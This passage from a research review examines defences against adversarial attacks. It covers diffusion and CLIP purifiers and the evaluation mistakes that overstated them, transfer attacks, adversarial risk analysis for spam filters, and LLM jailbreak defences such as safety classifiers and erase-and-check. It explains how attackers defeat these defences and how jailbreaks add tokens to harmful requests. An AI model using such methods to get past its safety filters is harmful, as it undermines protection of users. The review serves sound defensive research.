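The first five defences started from a model that was already robust. None improved it, and four made it worse. Three of those four drops are two points or less, about the sampling error on the 1,000 images used in most of these tests, so it is safer to read them as no gain than as harm. The fourth, from 49.3% to 43.8%, is harder to dismiss as sampling error.

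The designers had overestimated their defences, several of them because they ran AutoAttack on the underlying model and then tested the defended model on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it usually fails against a robust model, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. The stabilising layer's robust accuracy was 60.9% in a test of this kind, but it fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used the most damaging images the search had found, whether or not they had fooled the underlying model.

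The defence that raises confidence in the classifier's first answer couldn't have worked even in principle, because when that answer is wrong, the defence raises confidence in the wrong answer. It hinders attacks that use gradients or probabilities by making the loss surface very flat. But an attack that used only the predicted labels, with 10,000 queries per image, reduced the defended and undefended models to the same accuracy, 66.6%.

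The method that corrects internal values achieved 50% robust accuracy according to its designers, who also argued that an adaptive attack on it was infeasible. When Croce and colleagues reproduced the original test, they got only 34.5%, which is the figure in the table. An attack using an approximate gradient reduced the accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger attack using the same approximation reduced it to 5.6%.

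The last row is the most favourable to operation-time defence. The original evaluation of this purifier used gradients computed as if it returned its input unchanged, although every step of it was differentiable. When the attack used the true gradient, averaged over 200 runs at each of ten steps, robust accuracy fell from 69.71% to 33.7%. The underlying classifier had no robustness, so the purifier seems to contribute something. But an adversarially trained model of the same period reached about 66% in a single pass, and this purifier takes 176 times as long as its classifier alone.

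Croce and colleagues still consider such defences worth pursuing. They suggest, for example, that if the defender does more computation, the attacker might have to do even more.

### Diffusion purifiers

The denoiser in the last row resembles DiffPure, whose robust accuracy had already fallen from 70% to 47% in a later test. *ADBM* (2024) judged even the later adaptive tests insufficient and used full gradients averaged over many more runs. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in how the earlier attack programs computed gradients. Some averaged over too few runs. In others, rounding made the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels when the program recomputed its steps for the gradient. For purifiers that use the received image to guide the denoising, the programs left that influence out of the gradient.

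Kassis and colleagues also object that most earlier studies purified the final attacked image only once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. Suppose the classifier gets an attacked image wrong after 20% of purifications. A single trial will record a success for the defence four times out of five, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had made the same criticism in *DiffHammer*, and their stricter measure counts the defence as successful only if the classifier is right after every one of several purifications.

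With corrected gradients and this stricter measure, Kassis and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. That result matters more when attackers can retry freely, as spammers can, than when the system can block them after a few attempts, as a login system can. The stricter measure doesn't affect a fixed network, which gives the same answer every time. It would lower a random purifier's accuracy on clean images too, so the 17.19% figure isn't comparable with a clean accuracy measured with single trials.

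A majority vote over several purified copies makes the result depend much less on chance. Kassis and colleagues recommend it, and found that it gave partial protection against attacks with an ordinary norm budget. They then designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, producing smooth patterns instead of scattered noise. This attack uses a perceptual score, rather than an L∞ budget, to limit how different the image looks. It reduced robust accuracy to about 0% even with the vote. This doesn't show that adversarially trained models would do better against the same patterns, since such models are often weak against changes they weren't trained on.

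Kassis and colleagues offer a theorem to explain these failures. Purification relies on the denoiser to produce only natural-looking images, but the denoiser is a neural network whose output depends on the received image. They prove that an attack which follows the gradient through the whole purifier steers its outputs towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem describes what the attack optimises, but experiments are needed to show how well it succeeds.

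*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests diffusion purifiers against an attacker who knows both the defence and the random numbers it will use. The purifiers had little ability to remove an attack under these conditions, so most of their robustness came from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. This uncertainty protects the model as long as the noise stays secret, but an attacker can average over the possible noise.

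### The CLIPure correction

A different kind of purifier improves the image by repeated small corrections, and here testers can make a mistake that no amount of averaging will fix. Each correction has the form

z_{t+1} = z_t − η × g′(z_t)

where z_t is the current version of the image, g measures how unlike a clean image it is, and η is the step size. To see how a change in the received image affects the result, the attacker needs the derivative of this step. For a single pixel, it is 1 − η × g″(z_t).

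If η is 0.1 and g″ is 15, the derivative is −0.5, so raising the pixel before the correction lowers it afterwards. An attacker who treats the correction as a constant gets a derivative of 1 and pushes the pixel the wrong way. PyTorch, a software library many researchers use, leaves out the g″ term unless the programmer asks for it.

Wesego and Rooshenas found this omission in the published test of CLIPure, which purifies images using CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. In that test, its two versions had robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10. With the missing term restored, both scored 0.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget of 8/255.

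Wesego and Rooshenas design competing purifiers, but this conflict of interest hardly matters here because anyone can check a successful attack by running the altered images through the defence. High robust accuracy is much harder to confirm, because someone may later find a better attack.

### Attacks that carry over from one purifier to another

The usual reply is that real attackers rarely have the defender's parameters, let alone a way to compute gradients through a purifier. Some recent work tests defences under this assumption. For example, *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) tests its defence against attacks prepared on a different model. The defence is for classifiers that keep adapting to incoming images, where a manipulated image can also worsen predictions for later, unmanipulated ones.

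Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested how much keeping a defence secret protects it. They put eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ImageNet classifier. Some used simple blurring or JPEG compression, and others used diffusion models. The attacker had no access to these purifiers and made no queries. It prepared each image against a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model with three denoising steps, using 40 gradient steps averaged over five runs. The L∞ budget was 4/255, and preparing an image took 2.3 minutes.

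These images fooled the classifier 79.5% of the time on average across the eight purifiers, with rates ranging from 58.0% to 96.2%. An ordinary attack that ignored purification succeeded only 16.5% of the time. Blurring, JPEG compression and one of the diffusion purifiers were the easiest to beat, but DiffPure still failed on 63.6% of the images.

Keeping the purifier secret is therefore weak protection if similar ones are public. The experiment is less informative about keeping the whole system secret, because the attacker used the defender's exact classifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier isn't enough for an attack to carry over. When they prepared the attack against a simple blurring filter, it succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. This helps explain why the attacks carry over, but it doesn't show how well they would work against an unknown classifier.

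Attacks made on one of four adversarially trained classifiers and used against another succeeded 5.8% of the time on average at the same budget. This was a harder task because the attacker's whole classifier differed from the defender's, so the rate does not show that training-time defences share fewer weaknesses.

### Gains that survive strong tests

Räber and colleagues tried hard to break CRDR, the compressor in the opening example, and only partly succeeded. Its realism setting controls how much plausible detail it adds when it reconstructs an image. After 400 attack steps at 4/255, robust accuracy was 19.2% with high realism and 7.7% with low realism. Between 200 and 400 steps, accuracy with high realism fell by less than one percentage point, so the attack had nearly stopped improving.

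Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes attacks harder without hiding the gradient, but their evidence is weaker for the second claim. They found that the loss surface around attacked images was about six times rougher with either version of CRDR than without compression. High realism didn't increase the roughness, but the roughness could still cause a tester to miss better attacks on both versions.

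Even if the reported gain is accurate, it is modest. The best adversarially trained ImageNet model reaches about 60% accuracy under attack at this budget, and CRDR lowers clean accuracy to 62%. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of eleven leading robust models from RobustBench, and it reduced the accuracy of every one. CRDR's main advantage is speed. The compressor and classifier together take about four times as long as the classifier alone, while a diffusion defence in the same comparison took more than 7,200 times as long.

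Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of testing because its certificates don't depend on which attacks anyone has tried. However, the certified radii are small and the computation is heavy, and Kassis and colleagues also object that attackers can make changes outside the radius that people still won't notice. These objections limit where certificates are useful, but an issued certificate is still more reliable than most of the measured accuracies above.

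### Whether rejecting inputs is easier

An operation-time defence can reject a suspicious input instead of recovering the right label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting such inputs isn't much easier than classifying them correctly, at least if computation is unlimited.

Suppose a detector withstands attacks up to a distance ε. It accepts the clean original x and labels it correctly, and for every altered version within ε it either gives the right label or rejects the input. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands attacks up to ε/2:

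1. Run the detector on the received input x', and use its label if it accepts.
2. If it rejects, search for any input within ε/2 of x' that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search always succeeds, because x lies within ε/2 of x' and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different input, that input is also within ε/2 of x' and therefore within ε of x, where the detector never accepts an input with the wrong label.

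With ε = 8, for example, an attacker can move a clean original from 0 to as far as 4. The search then covers the range from 0 to 8, where every accepted point has the right label.

The constructed classifier is a kind of purifier, since it replaces a suspicious input with a nearby acceptable one. The search in step 2 is generally intractable for a neural network. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier that withstands attacks up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that withstands attacks up to ε, by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This detector correctly accepts clean inputs only as often as the classifier was robust on them. Allowing a defence to reject inputs therefore about doubles the size of the attacks it can withstand.

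The theorem can be used to check claims about detectors. One detector reportedly handled 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at an L2 distance of 2.9, which would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier achieved 30% at that distance. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any in existence. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks. One designer claimed success on handwritten digits at a distance greater than the average gap between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one with the other.

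These implied classifiers would need enormous computation, so it is logically possible that the detectors were as good as claimed. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because robustness seems to be limited more by a shortage of data than of computation, but acknowledges that the question is open. The question is also central to operation-time defence in general, because if extra computation on each input can't add much robustness, purifiers that use a lot of computation have little to offer beyond what they learned from their training data.

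Vashagh and Razavi-Far make a more believable claim for their verifier. They attacked it directly on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. About 57% of the altered images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, whether or not it had been trained on that attack procedure. By Tramèr's argument, stopping roughly 40% of attacks at this distance implies a classifier with about 40% robust accuracy at 4/255. That is plausible, since adversarial training had reached 79% there by 2021. With an L2 attack, which the verifier hadn't been trained on, 95.6% got past.

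### The best response to origin inference

An attacker who knows the defender uses origin inference will choose the change that looks most innocent under the defender's calculation. For the two-word spam filter, this choice can be calculated exactly. A spammer whose message contains "prize" can add "meeting" or leave the message unchanged. The filter's output depends on how often the defender thinks spammers add "meeting".

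| Forecast share of such spam with "meeting" added | Probability of spam, "prize" only | Probability of spam, both words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 35% |
| 47% | 84% | 84% |
| 70% | 75% | 88% |
| 95% | 34% | 91% |

The spammer gets through by adding the word if the forecast chance of that is 0%, and by leaving the message unchanged if it is 95%. With any forecast between about 5% and 90%, both versions of the message have a probability of being spam above one half, so a filter with that threshold blocks both. At 47%, the spammer has no reason to prefer either version, so this forecast is an equilibrium of the kind that adversarial risk analysis was meant to avoid computing.

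So origin inference can survive an attacker who knows everything about it, as long as the attacker can make only the changes included in the model. But the filter blocks all legitimate mail containing "prize", 10% of the total, while the ordinary filter blocks only half of that. A spammer who found a way to disguise the word "prize" itself would get through, because the defender gave that change a probability of zero.

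On images, the attacker can't list the options and would instead follow the gradient of the whole defence. The version that reweights stored images looks vulnerable to this. In the earlier example, the attacked versions of two stored images lay at squared distances of 40 and 41 from the received image, and the stored image with the nearer version got almost all the weight. Suppose the two stored images show different digits and their attacked versions are 9 apart. Moving the received image by 0.06 in the right direction would then make the other attacked version nearer and reverse the answer. The attacks in Arce and colleagues' experiments had an L2 budget of 2, more than thirty times that distance.

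The sampling version would be harder to test because it has all three features that have misled testers of purifiers: it is random, it takes a long time to run, and its decision to keep or discard a simulated original has no gradient. Without the corrections described above, a high robust accuracy for this defence would be weak evidence of robustness.

Published tests of origin inference mostly use the attacker that the defender expected, and the attacks in the digit experiments seem to have been aimed at the undefended network. Wesego and Rooshenas came closer to testing a fully informed attacker in their experiments with AAOpt and the version of TARO with a learned attacker term. Both methods kept robust accuracy above 85% when the attack followed the gradient through the entire purification. Against the smooth patterns from *DiffBreak*, they scored 85.4% and 90.1%, while a version of DiffPure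 fell to 0%.

These are the best results for any defence with an attacker model against an attack aimed at the defence itself, but there are reasons for caution. The full-gradient test used a form of AutoAttack, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* found the standard version weaker against diffusion purifiers than a plain gradient attack averaged over many runs. The test with smooth patterns used only 64 images, repeated three times. The designers also ran both tests themselves, as did the designers of all nine defences in the table.

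## What happens when the defender is wrong about the attacker

In the two-word spam filter, the defender's forecast of how often spammers add "meeting" can be badly wrong without changing any of the filter's decisions. If blocking a legitimate message is as bad as letting spam through, the filter blocks spam containing "prize", with or without "meeting", for any forecast between about 4.6% and 90%. With a lower forecast, it lets through the spam with "meeting" added, and with a higher one, it lets through the spam without it.

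The table shows the percentage of all mail that the filter gets wrong. Like the thresholds, these figures were calculated for the invented example and are not experimental results.

| Forecast | No spammer adds the word | 70% add it | All add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4.6% | 12.6 | 33.9 | 43.0 |
| Between 4.6% and 90% | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Above 90% | 41.4 | 20.1 | 11.0 |

A defender who knows little about spammers loses little by making a moderate forecast, which is never more than 3 points worse than the best forecast. A confident forecast can be about 30 points worse.

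This safety margin disappears if blocking legitimate mail is much worse than missing spam. With the earlier score of −10 instead of −1 for a blocked legitimate message, the filter blocks messages with both words only if its forecast is above 49%, and messages with only "prize" only if its forecast is below 46%. No forecast meets both conditions, so a spammer who knows the forecast can always get through.

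The defender can also make the mistake of leaving out a possible change altogether. Suppose spammers learn to disguise the word "prize", so that a message with only that word arrives with neither of the two words. The filter would block such messages only if the defender thought that more than 64% of these spammers used the disguise, and it would then also block 45% of legitimate mail. Even a correct forecast would therefore help little, because the disguised spam looks like ordinary mail.

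### Spammers with unexpected beliefs

Naveiro and colleagues used the UCI emails to test how well ACRA works when its forecasts are wrong. They varied the spammer's belief about how likely the filter is to catch each version of a message. In one design, they drew this belief from a beta distribution centred on the value the defender assumed. In the other, they added a random error to the assumed value that was equally likely to be positive or negative. They compared ACRA with a common-knowledge filter, which treats the assumed value as certain.

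When spammers' beliefs stayed close to the assumed values, the common-knowledge filter did about as well as ACRA configured with little uncertainty. ACRA configured with a lot of uncertainty did worse, because it allowed for behaviour that rarely occurred. When spammers' beliefs varied widely, the common-knowledge filter became less accurate and ACRA held up better. Across all combinations of assumed and actual variation, ACRA's accuracy stayed above 89% in the beta design and above 87% in the other, compared with 76% for naive Bayes under the original attack.

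These are good results, but both designs centred the simulated spammers on the defender's beliefs, so the defender was still roughly right on average. A spammer who systematically misjudges the filter would be a harder test. For example, one who thinks added words never help would leave every message unaltered, an outcome to which ACRA assigns a low probability. The experiments also didn't vary the spammer's costs or the kinds of change available.

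The beta design also limits how far the two sides can disagree. Suppose the defender assumes the spammer estimates a 90% chance of being caught. Even with the largest variance the design allows, only about one simulated spammer in 500 would think the message more likely than not to get through.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Each side has to guess what the other believes about it, and this guessing could go on indefinitely. Centring the spammer's beliefs on the defender's cuts the guessing short. Each further step needs probabilities that are harder to justify. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping when the defender has no more information and using a distribution that favours no particular answer. In their experiments, they stop at the first step.

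Level-k thinking, which Gallego Alcalá uses for games that a learning program plays repeatedly against an opponent, also cuts off the regress after a fixed number of steps. In the two-word example, the number of steps matters a great deal:

1. A filter that ignores attackers lets through messages with both words.
2. A spammer who expects this adds "meeting".
3. A filter that is certain of this blocks messages with both words but lets through those with only "prize".
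4. A spammer who expects that leaves the message alone, and a filter that is certain of this makes the same decisions as one that ignores attackers.

Further steps repeat the cycle, much as the defender's results alternated in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game, so deeper reasoning doesn't improve the forecast. The defender needs to reason exactly one step further than the spammer, but can only guess how far the spammer reasons. With equal penalties, spreading the probability over several depths of reasoning gives a moderate forecast, which blocks both versions.

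Gallego Alcalá reached a similar conclusion in simulated games. A player at level 2 coped with a wide range of opponents, but a player at level 3 needed a mixture of opponent models. In the thesis, Gallego Alcalá recommends starting at a low level, trying the next one for a while and keeping it only if results improve. This is sensible advice for defenders who soon find out which of their decisions were wrong, but many defenders do not find out soon.

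### Limiting the attacker's gain

Game theorists can also end the regress by choosing a classifier that limits what an attacker can gain from any move. The common-knowledge filter in the ACRA experiments represents this approach poorly because it assumes a single known opponent. Roussillon and Loiseau allow several types of attacker with different aims, and the defender doesn't know which type is behind a given attack.

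Their example of credit card fraud shows how the equilibrium works. A fraudster gains the amount of the transaction, A, if it goes through and nothing if the bank catches it. The bank decides on the largest expected gain, G, that it is willing to allow, and flags a transaction with probability

max(0, 1 − G/A)

If G is €70, the bank flags a €700 transaction 90% of the time and a €100 transaction 30% of the time. The fraudster's expected gain is €70 in both cases, and lower for any transaction under €70. The bank doesn't need to predict which amount the fraudster will choose, because the fraudster can't gain more than €70 on average with any amount. A lower G stops more fraud but also blocks more legitimate payments.

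When there are several types of attacker, the bank sets a separate limit for each. The probability that it flags a transaction is the highest that any of these limits requires. The strategy therefore needs only one number per type, however many inputs are possible.

The defender can also learn these numbers during operation, without knowing in advance how common attacks are, how common each type is or what legitimate inputs look like. After each attack, the learning procedure slightly lowers the limit for that type of attacker. After a legitimate input that the classifier might have flagged, it raises the relevant limit. The adjustments get smaller over time.

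Roussillon and Loiseau measure the result by regret, the difference between the defender's total loss and the loss from the best fixed strategy in hindsight. They prove that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the bound on average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. If a filter with 54 words instead learned a separate probability for every possible message, the corresponding bound would become useful only after about 10³² messages.

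This handles uncertainty about which kind of attacker the defender faces well, but it requires other assumptions. The defender has to list the types, know what each gains from every input it sees, and find out after each decision whether it was an attack and of which type. A bank may eventually learn this about a disputed payment, but the operator of a spam filter often won't. The theory also assumes that attackers respond optimally and that their gains mirror the defender's losses. It can include attackers who follow a fixed routine, but not those whose routine changes over time. An attacker whose aim isn't on the list can still surprise the defender.

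### Changes that training left out

Adversarial training doesn't require the defender to predict which change the attacker will choose, but it can fail badly against changes outside the set the defender planned for, as Maini and colleagues' digit network did under L2 attacks. Purifiers and smoothing certificates depend less on the kind of change, but they still depend on its size.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares two attacks on detectors that developers keep updating as malware changes. One makes small changes to every pixel of the image that represents a program. The other, MalGuise, makes a few changes to the program itself while preserving its structure. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from the pixel attack, and training against pixel changes didn't consistently help against MalGuise. Allowing larger pixel changes in training wasn't reliably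 better than allowing only small ones. This matters because malware authors have to keep their programs working but have no reason to keep the pixel changes small.

Protection against one attack sometimes carries over to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that rank search results or rate text. Training against inserted content protected most clearly against insertions and usually helped less against swapped words. But for reward models, which rate the answers of other AI models, the same training worked well against both. This difference would have been hard to predict.

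The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which covers 1,440 combinations of image model, training method and dataset. Every model was trained against L∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, then tested on clean images, on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and on ordinary damage such as blur and snow. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. After long fine-tuning, the average correlation between tests was 0.80 (0.85 for large models and 0.61 for small ones). The best model averaged 66% accuracy over all tests and datasets.

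A developer can use these correlations to choose between models, but not to conclude that a model will keep its accuracy when the attack changes. One model can outperform another on every test and still be much less accurate under an unfamiliar attack than under a familiar one.

A defender can also expect the right kind of change but the wrong size. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that models trained for one budget (the maximum size of the change) degrade substantially at others. It proposes a single network trained on many budgets, with an adjustable setting for the expected budget. On CIFAR-10, even when the setting didn't match the actual attack, this network did better than a model trained only for the budget in the setting. The defender can change the setting during operation without retraining, but this helps only if the new attack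 differs in strength and not in kind.

Developers can train a model against several kinds of attack at once. They can use the most damaging attack on each image, average the loss over all the attacks, or pick an attack at random for each batch of images. Random choice takes the least computation because the other two methods require running every attack on every image.

Arce and colleagues go further and claim that training against a distribution of attacks can protect a model from entirely different kinds of attack. Their network with noisy one-step training classified 84% of digits correctly under an attack that uses half its steps to cause errors and half to make the network uncertain, compared with 53% for the undefended network. But this attack also follows gradients within the same L2 budget, so it is fairly similar to the attacks used in training. The result is much weaker evidence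 of protection when attacks differ as much as the two malware attacks do.

### How often attacks happen

A defender may prepare for the right attack but greatly overestimate how often it happens. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) treats the choice between an ordinary and a robust model as a game. If the attacker can influence only a small share of inputs, the defender may do better with the ordinary model, even if the attacker uses every opportunity. The paper suggests that this share could be as low as 1% in practice.

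If 1% of images were attacked, the undefended model would be wrong on 1.5% of all images and the robust model on 6.5%, based on the earlier CIFAR-10 figures and counting all mistakes equally.

### How quickly a defence can adapt

Gallego Alcalá argues that operation-time defences adapt better because a defender who finds a mistake in the attacker model can correct it without retraining the classifier. Where their extra computation for each input is a problem, the thesis suggests defending during training instead, and retraining when attackers change their behaviour. The thesis doesn't measure how quickly either kind of defence recovers from a new attack. Neither do the experiments of Arce and colleagues, which compare the two kinds under a fixed set of attacks.

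The argument is convincing for the spam filter, because changing the forecast from 70% to 95% takes one edit and the new forecast applies to the next message. It is less convincing when the attacker model is a neural network, as in Wesego and Rooshenas's purifiers with a learned attacker term, because the defender has to retrain that network. In either case, the defender first has to notice the new attack and work out what the attacker is doing, which may well take longer than updating the defence.

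Retraining can also be faster than the argument suggests. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied a defender who learns about new attacks one at a time. They wanted the defender's model to be somewhat robust to a new attack from the start and more robust after a short grace period. They trained their models for 100 passes through the data at first, but for only 10 when a new attack appeared.

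A model that adapts to a new attack tends to lose its robustness to old ones. Dai and colleagues therefore measure union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every known attack. A model that is 70% accurate under one attack and 60% accurate under another has a union accuracy of 30% if the two attacks make it fail on entirely different images.

To reduce this forgetting, they add a penalty to the training loss:

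λ × average over images of [ max over x' of ‖h(x') − h(x)‖ ]

Here h(x) is the list of logits for the clean image, x' is an attacked version, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The method resembles logit pairing, but Dai and colleagues also explain why it should help with unfamiliar attacks. They prove that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the logits, plus a term for sampling error. If neither attack can move them far, a model that withstands one can't do much worse under the other. However, training directly limits this movement only under attacks the defender already knows, so the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness to new ones.

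In experiments, the penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48% for a sequence of attacks that changed pixel values, bent the image and altered its colours. In separate tests of the fine-tuning stage, the gain reached 7.85%.

Very short retraining may not be enough, though. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the best model's total score was 61% higher after 50 passes through the data than after five. Those models had to learn a new classification task as well as robustness, so adapting only to a new attack may be easier. Models that were already robust did best in the short runs, which supports Dai and colleagues' approach of starting from a robust model.

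Avoiding retraining would save the most with large image networks, but those are the models for which origin inference is still impractical.

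## The two kinds of defence in language and vision-language models

Retraining a large language model is very expensive, so developers have a strong reason to leave its parameters unchanged and add defences around it. A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, an attacker changes a harmful request so that the model answers it.

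When a language model decides whether to answer or refuse, the clean original is the plain request and the received input is the prompt that arrives. As with spam, only one side has a reason to tamper. But Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the attacker doesn't have to hide the change from people, so the small budgets used for images don't suit text. The added text can be longer than the request.

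### Training a model to keep refusing

Adversarial fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on attacked prompts, with refusals as the correct answers. Developers mix in ordinary prompts with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. This is adversarial training applied to text, but the most damaging change is harder to find than in images because a token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel value can, but only replaced with another token. The gradient is therefore only a rough guide to which replacement would do the most damage.

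Developers can avoid this search by attacking the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next:

min over θ of the average over harmful requests of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ, refusal) ]

Here h stands for the activations that a request produces at some layer, δ is the change to them, and the loss L grows as a refusal becomes less likely. Activations vary continuously, so a few gradient steps can find a damaging δ, as they do for images. The idea is that any successful jailbreak has to move the activations, so the training may also cover prompts nobody has written yet. But the budget ε has no clear meaning for text. Some changes within the budget may be impossible to produce with any prompt, and a real prompt may move the activations further than the budget allows.

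*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests its training method against attacks on both the prompt and the model's internals. It attacks each defended model with prompts optimised against that model, and separately removes internal features linked to refusal while leaving the prompt unchanged. It also measures how often the model still answers harmless prompts.

False refusals are the counterpart of lost clean accuracy. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025) found that most of the fine-tuning defences and most of the prompt-modifying defences it tested made models refuse more harmless requests, so a developer can't avoid false refusals just by moving the defence into training.

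### Classifiers and extra reasoning

The most common operation-time defence is a separate classifier that reads the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The developer can modify this classifier without changing the main model. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses ordinary language models as classifiers and puts the criteria in their instructions, including a rule to treat ambiguous requests as safe. In the paper's tests, Llama-3 Guard, a model built for this purpose, wrongly flagged more safe requests than these classifiers did.

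The rate of false refusals depends on the model as well as the check. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) measured it for models instructed to protect a password. GPT-4o-mini wrongly blocked at most 0.3% of ordinary users' prompts in setups without a simple text-matching rule and over 2% in setups with one. The older GPT-3.5-turbo wrongly blocked 3.2% to 11.0%. Rates were much higher for harmless prompts written to be difficult cases.

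*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks a model's answer while the model is still writing it. At random points, a fine-tuned copy of the model estimates how likely the words "illegal and unethical" are as a description of the text so far. If they are likely enough, the system stops and refuses. The original model writes the answer, so harmless answers that pass the check keep their quality.

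Across seven kinds of attack, this raised the average share of attacks stopped from 31.0% to 95.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% for Mistral-7B. Of the 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest, the system refused 18 with Qwen and 11 with Mistral. Checking at 20% of the steps worked best, but 5% was almost as good. Checking only the finished answer was much worse for Qwen, stopping between 28.8% and 61.5% of attempts in three of the attacks, compared with 87.9% to 96.0% when the system checked during writing. These are the designers' own figures, so they warrant the same caution as those for image purifiers.

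A model can also judge its own finished answer in a separate step. In the same tests, this stopped 80.1% of attacks on Qwen and 93.6% on Mistral. This defence depends on how well the model can judge. Two years earlier, in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) could get a similar check to work reasonably well on only one of three models.

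A model can also reason about a request before answering it. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes models to write down the intention behind a prompt first, using examples of such reasoning for both harmful and harmless prompts. The developer trains the model in advance, but the model has to write out its reasoning for every prompt. If it writes 200 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, it generates two thirds more text. The developer can allow more reasoning for risky subjects and less for others without retraining. However, the model bases its reasoning on the attacker's prompt, so the attacker may be able to mislead the reasoning too.

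### Erase-and-check

Stating the intention behind a prompt is an informal kind of origin inference. Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, does it by deletion and comes with a guarantee. Suppose a harmful request of 12 tokens arrives with five meaningless tokens added at the end. The defence works as follows:

1. Run a safety filter, a classifier that labels text as harmful or safe, on the whole prompt.
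2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder. Then delete the last two tokens, and so on, up to d tokens.
3. Refuse the prompt if the filter flags the whole prompt or any remainder.

If d is at least five, one of the remainders is exactly the original request. For any harmful request P and any added ending α of at most d tokens, this gives

average of erase-and-check(P + α) ≥ average of filter(P)

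where each function is 1 if it flags the text and 0 if it doesn't, and the averages run over a set of harmful requests. The share of attacked requests that the defence catches is therefore at least the share of plain requests that the filter catches. This holds for every possible ending, even if the attacker knows the defence. A developer can measure the guaranteed share without running any attack.

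The guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter catches in their plain form. Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of 520 such requests, so the other 8% have no protection. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, caught all 120 in its test set. But a filter that misses 2.5% of requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 120. The test requests also came from the same collection as the harmful training examples, so the filter may do worse on requests from elsewhere.

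Erase-and-check is a form of origin inference that doesn't use probabilities. It treats every text it can reach by the allowed deletions as a possible original, and refuses if any of them is harmful. Applied to the two-word spam filter with one deletion allowed, this rule would block every message with "prize", with or without "meeting". ACRA makes the same decisions with a moderate forecast and equal penalties. Erase-and-check doesn't require the defender to forecast anything, but it also doesn't let them discount a very unlikely original.

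The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table counts them for a received prompt of 50 tokens.

| Added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20, all at the end | 21 |
| Up to 20, in one block anywhere | 811 |
| Up to 3, scattered anywhere | 20,876 |
| Up to 6, scattered anywhere | 18.3 million |

For an added ending of up to d tokens, there are d + 1 versions of the prompt to check. For up to three scattered tokens in a 50-token prompt, there are 20,876, the number of ways to delete none, one, two or three of the 50. In Kumar and colleagues' measurements with DistilBERT, checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds for up to two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Checking for blocks of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds.

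More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each remainder of a safe prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 21 checks would flag about 2% of safe prompts and 20,876 would flag almost all of them. Real errors aren't independent, and the measured results are much better. With endings of up to 20 tokens, the defence labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the attacker could insert a block anywhere. DistilBERT stayed above 98%, probably because Kumar and colleagues had also trained it on fragments of safe prompts.

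They also tried versions that need less computation but lack the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the remainders caught over 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds. The attacks in this test targeted only the filter, so the result doesn't show how well this version would withstand an attack aimed at the whole procedure.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) extends erase-and-check to stored answers that a system reuses for similar questions, where an attacker may have planted a harmful entry. Erase-and-check flagged no harmless entries, while a language model acting as judge flagged 7.6% of them in one collection and 1.0% in another. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that erase-and-check gave almost no benefit on average against harmful prompts in which no short, removable string carries the attack. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't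 apply to those prompts.

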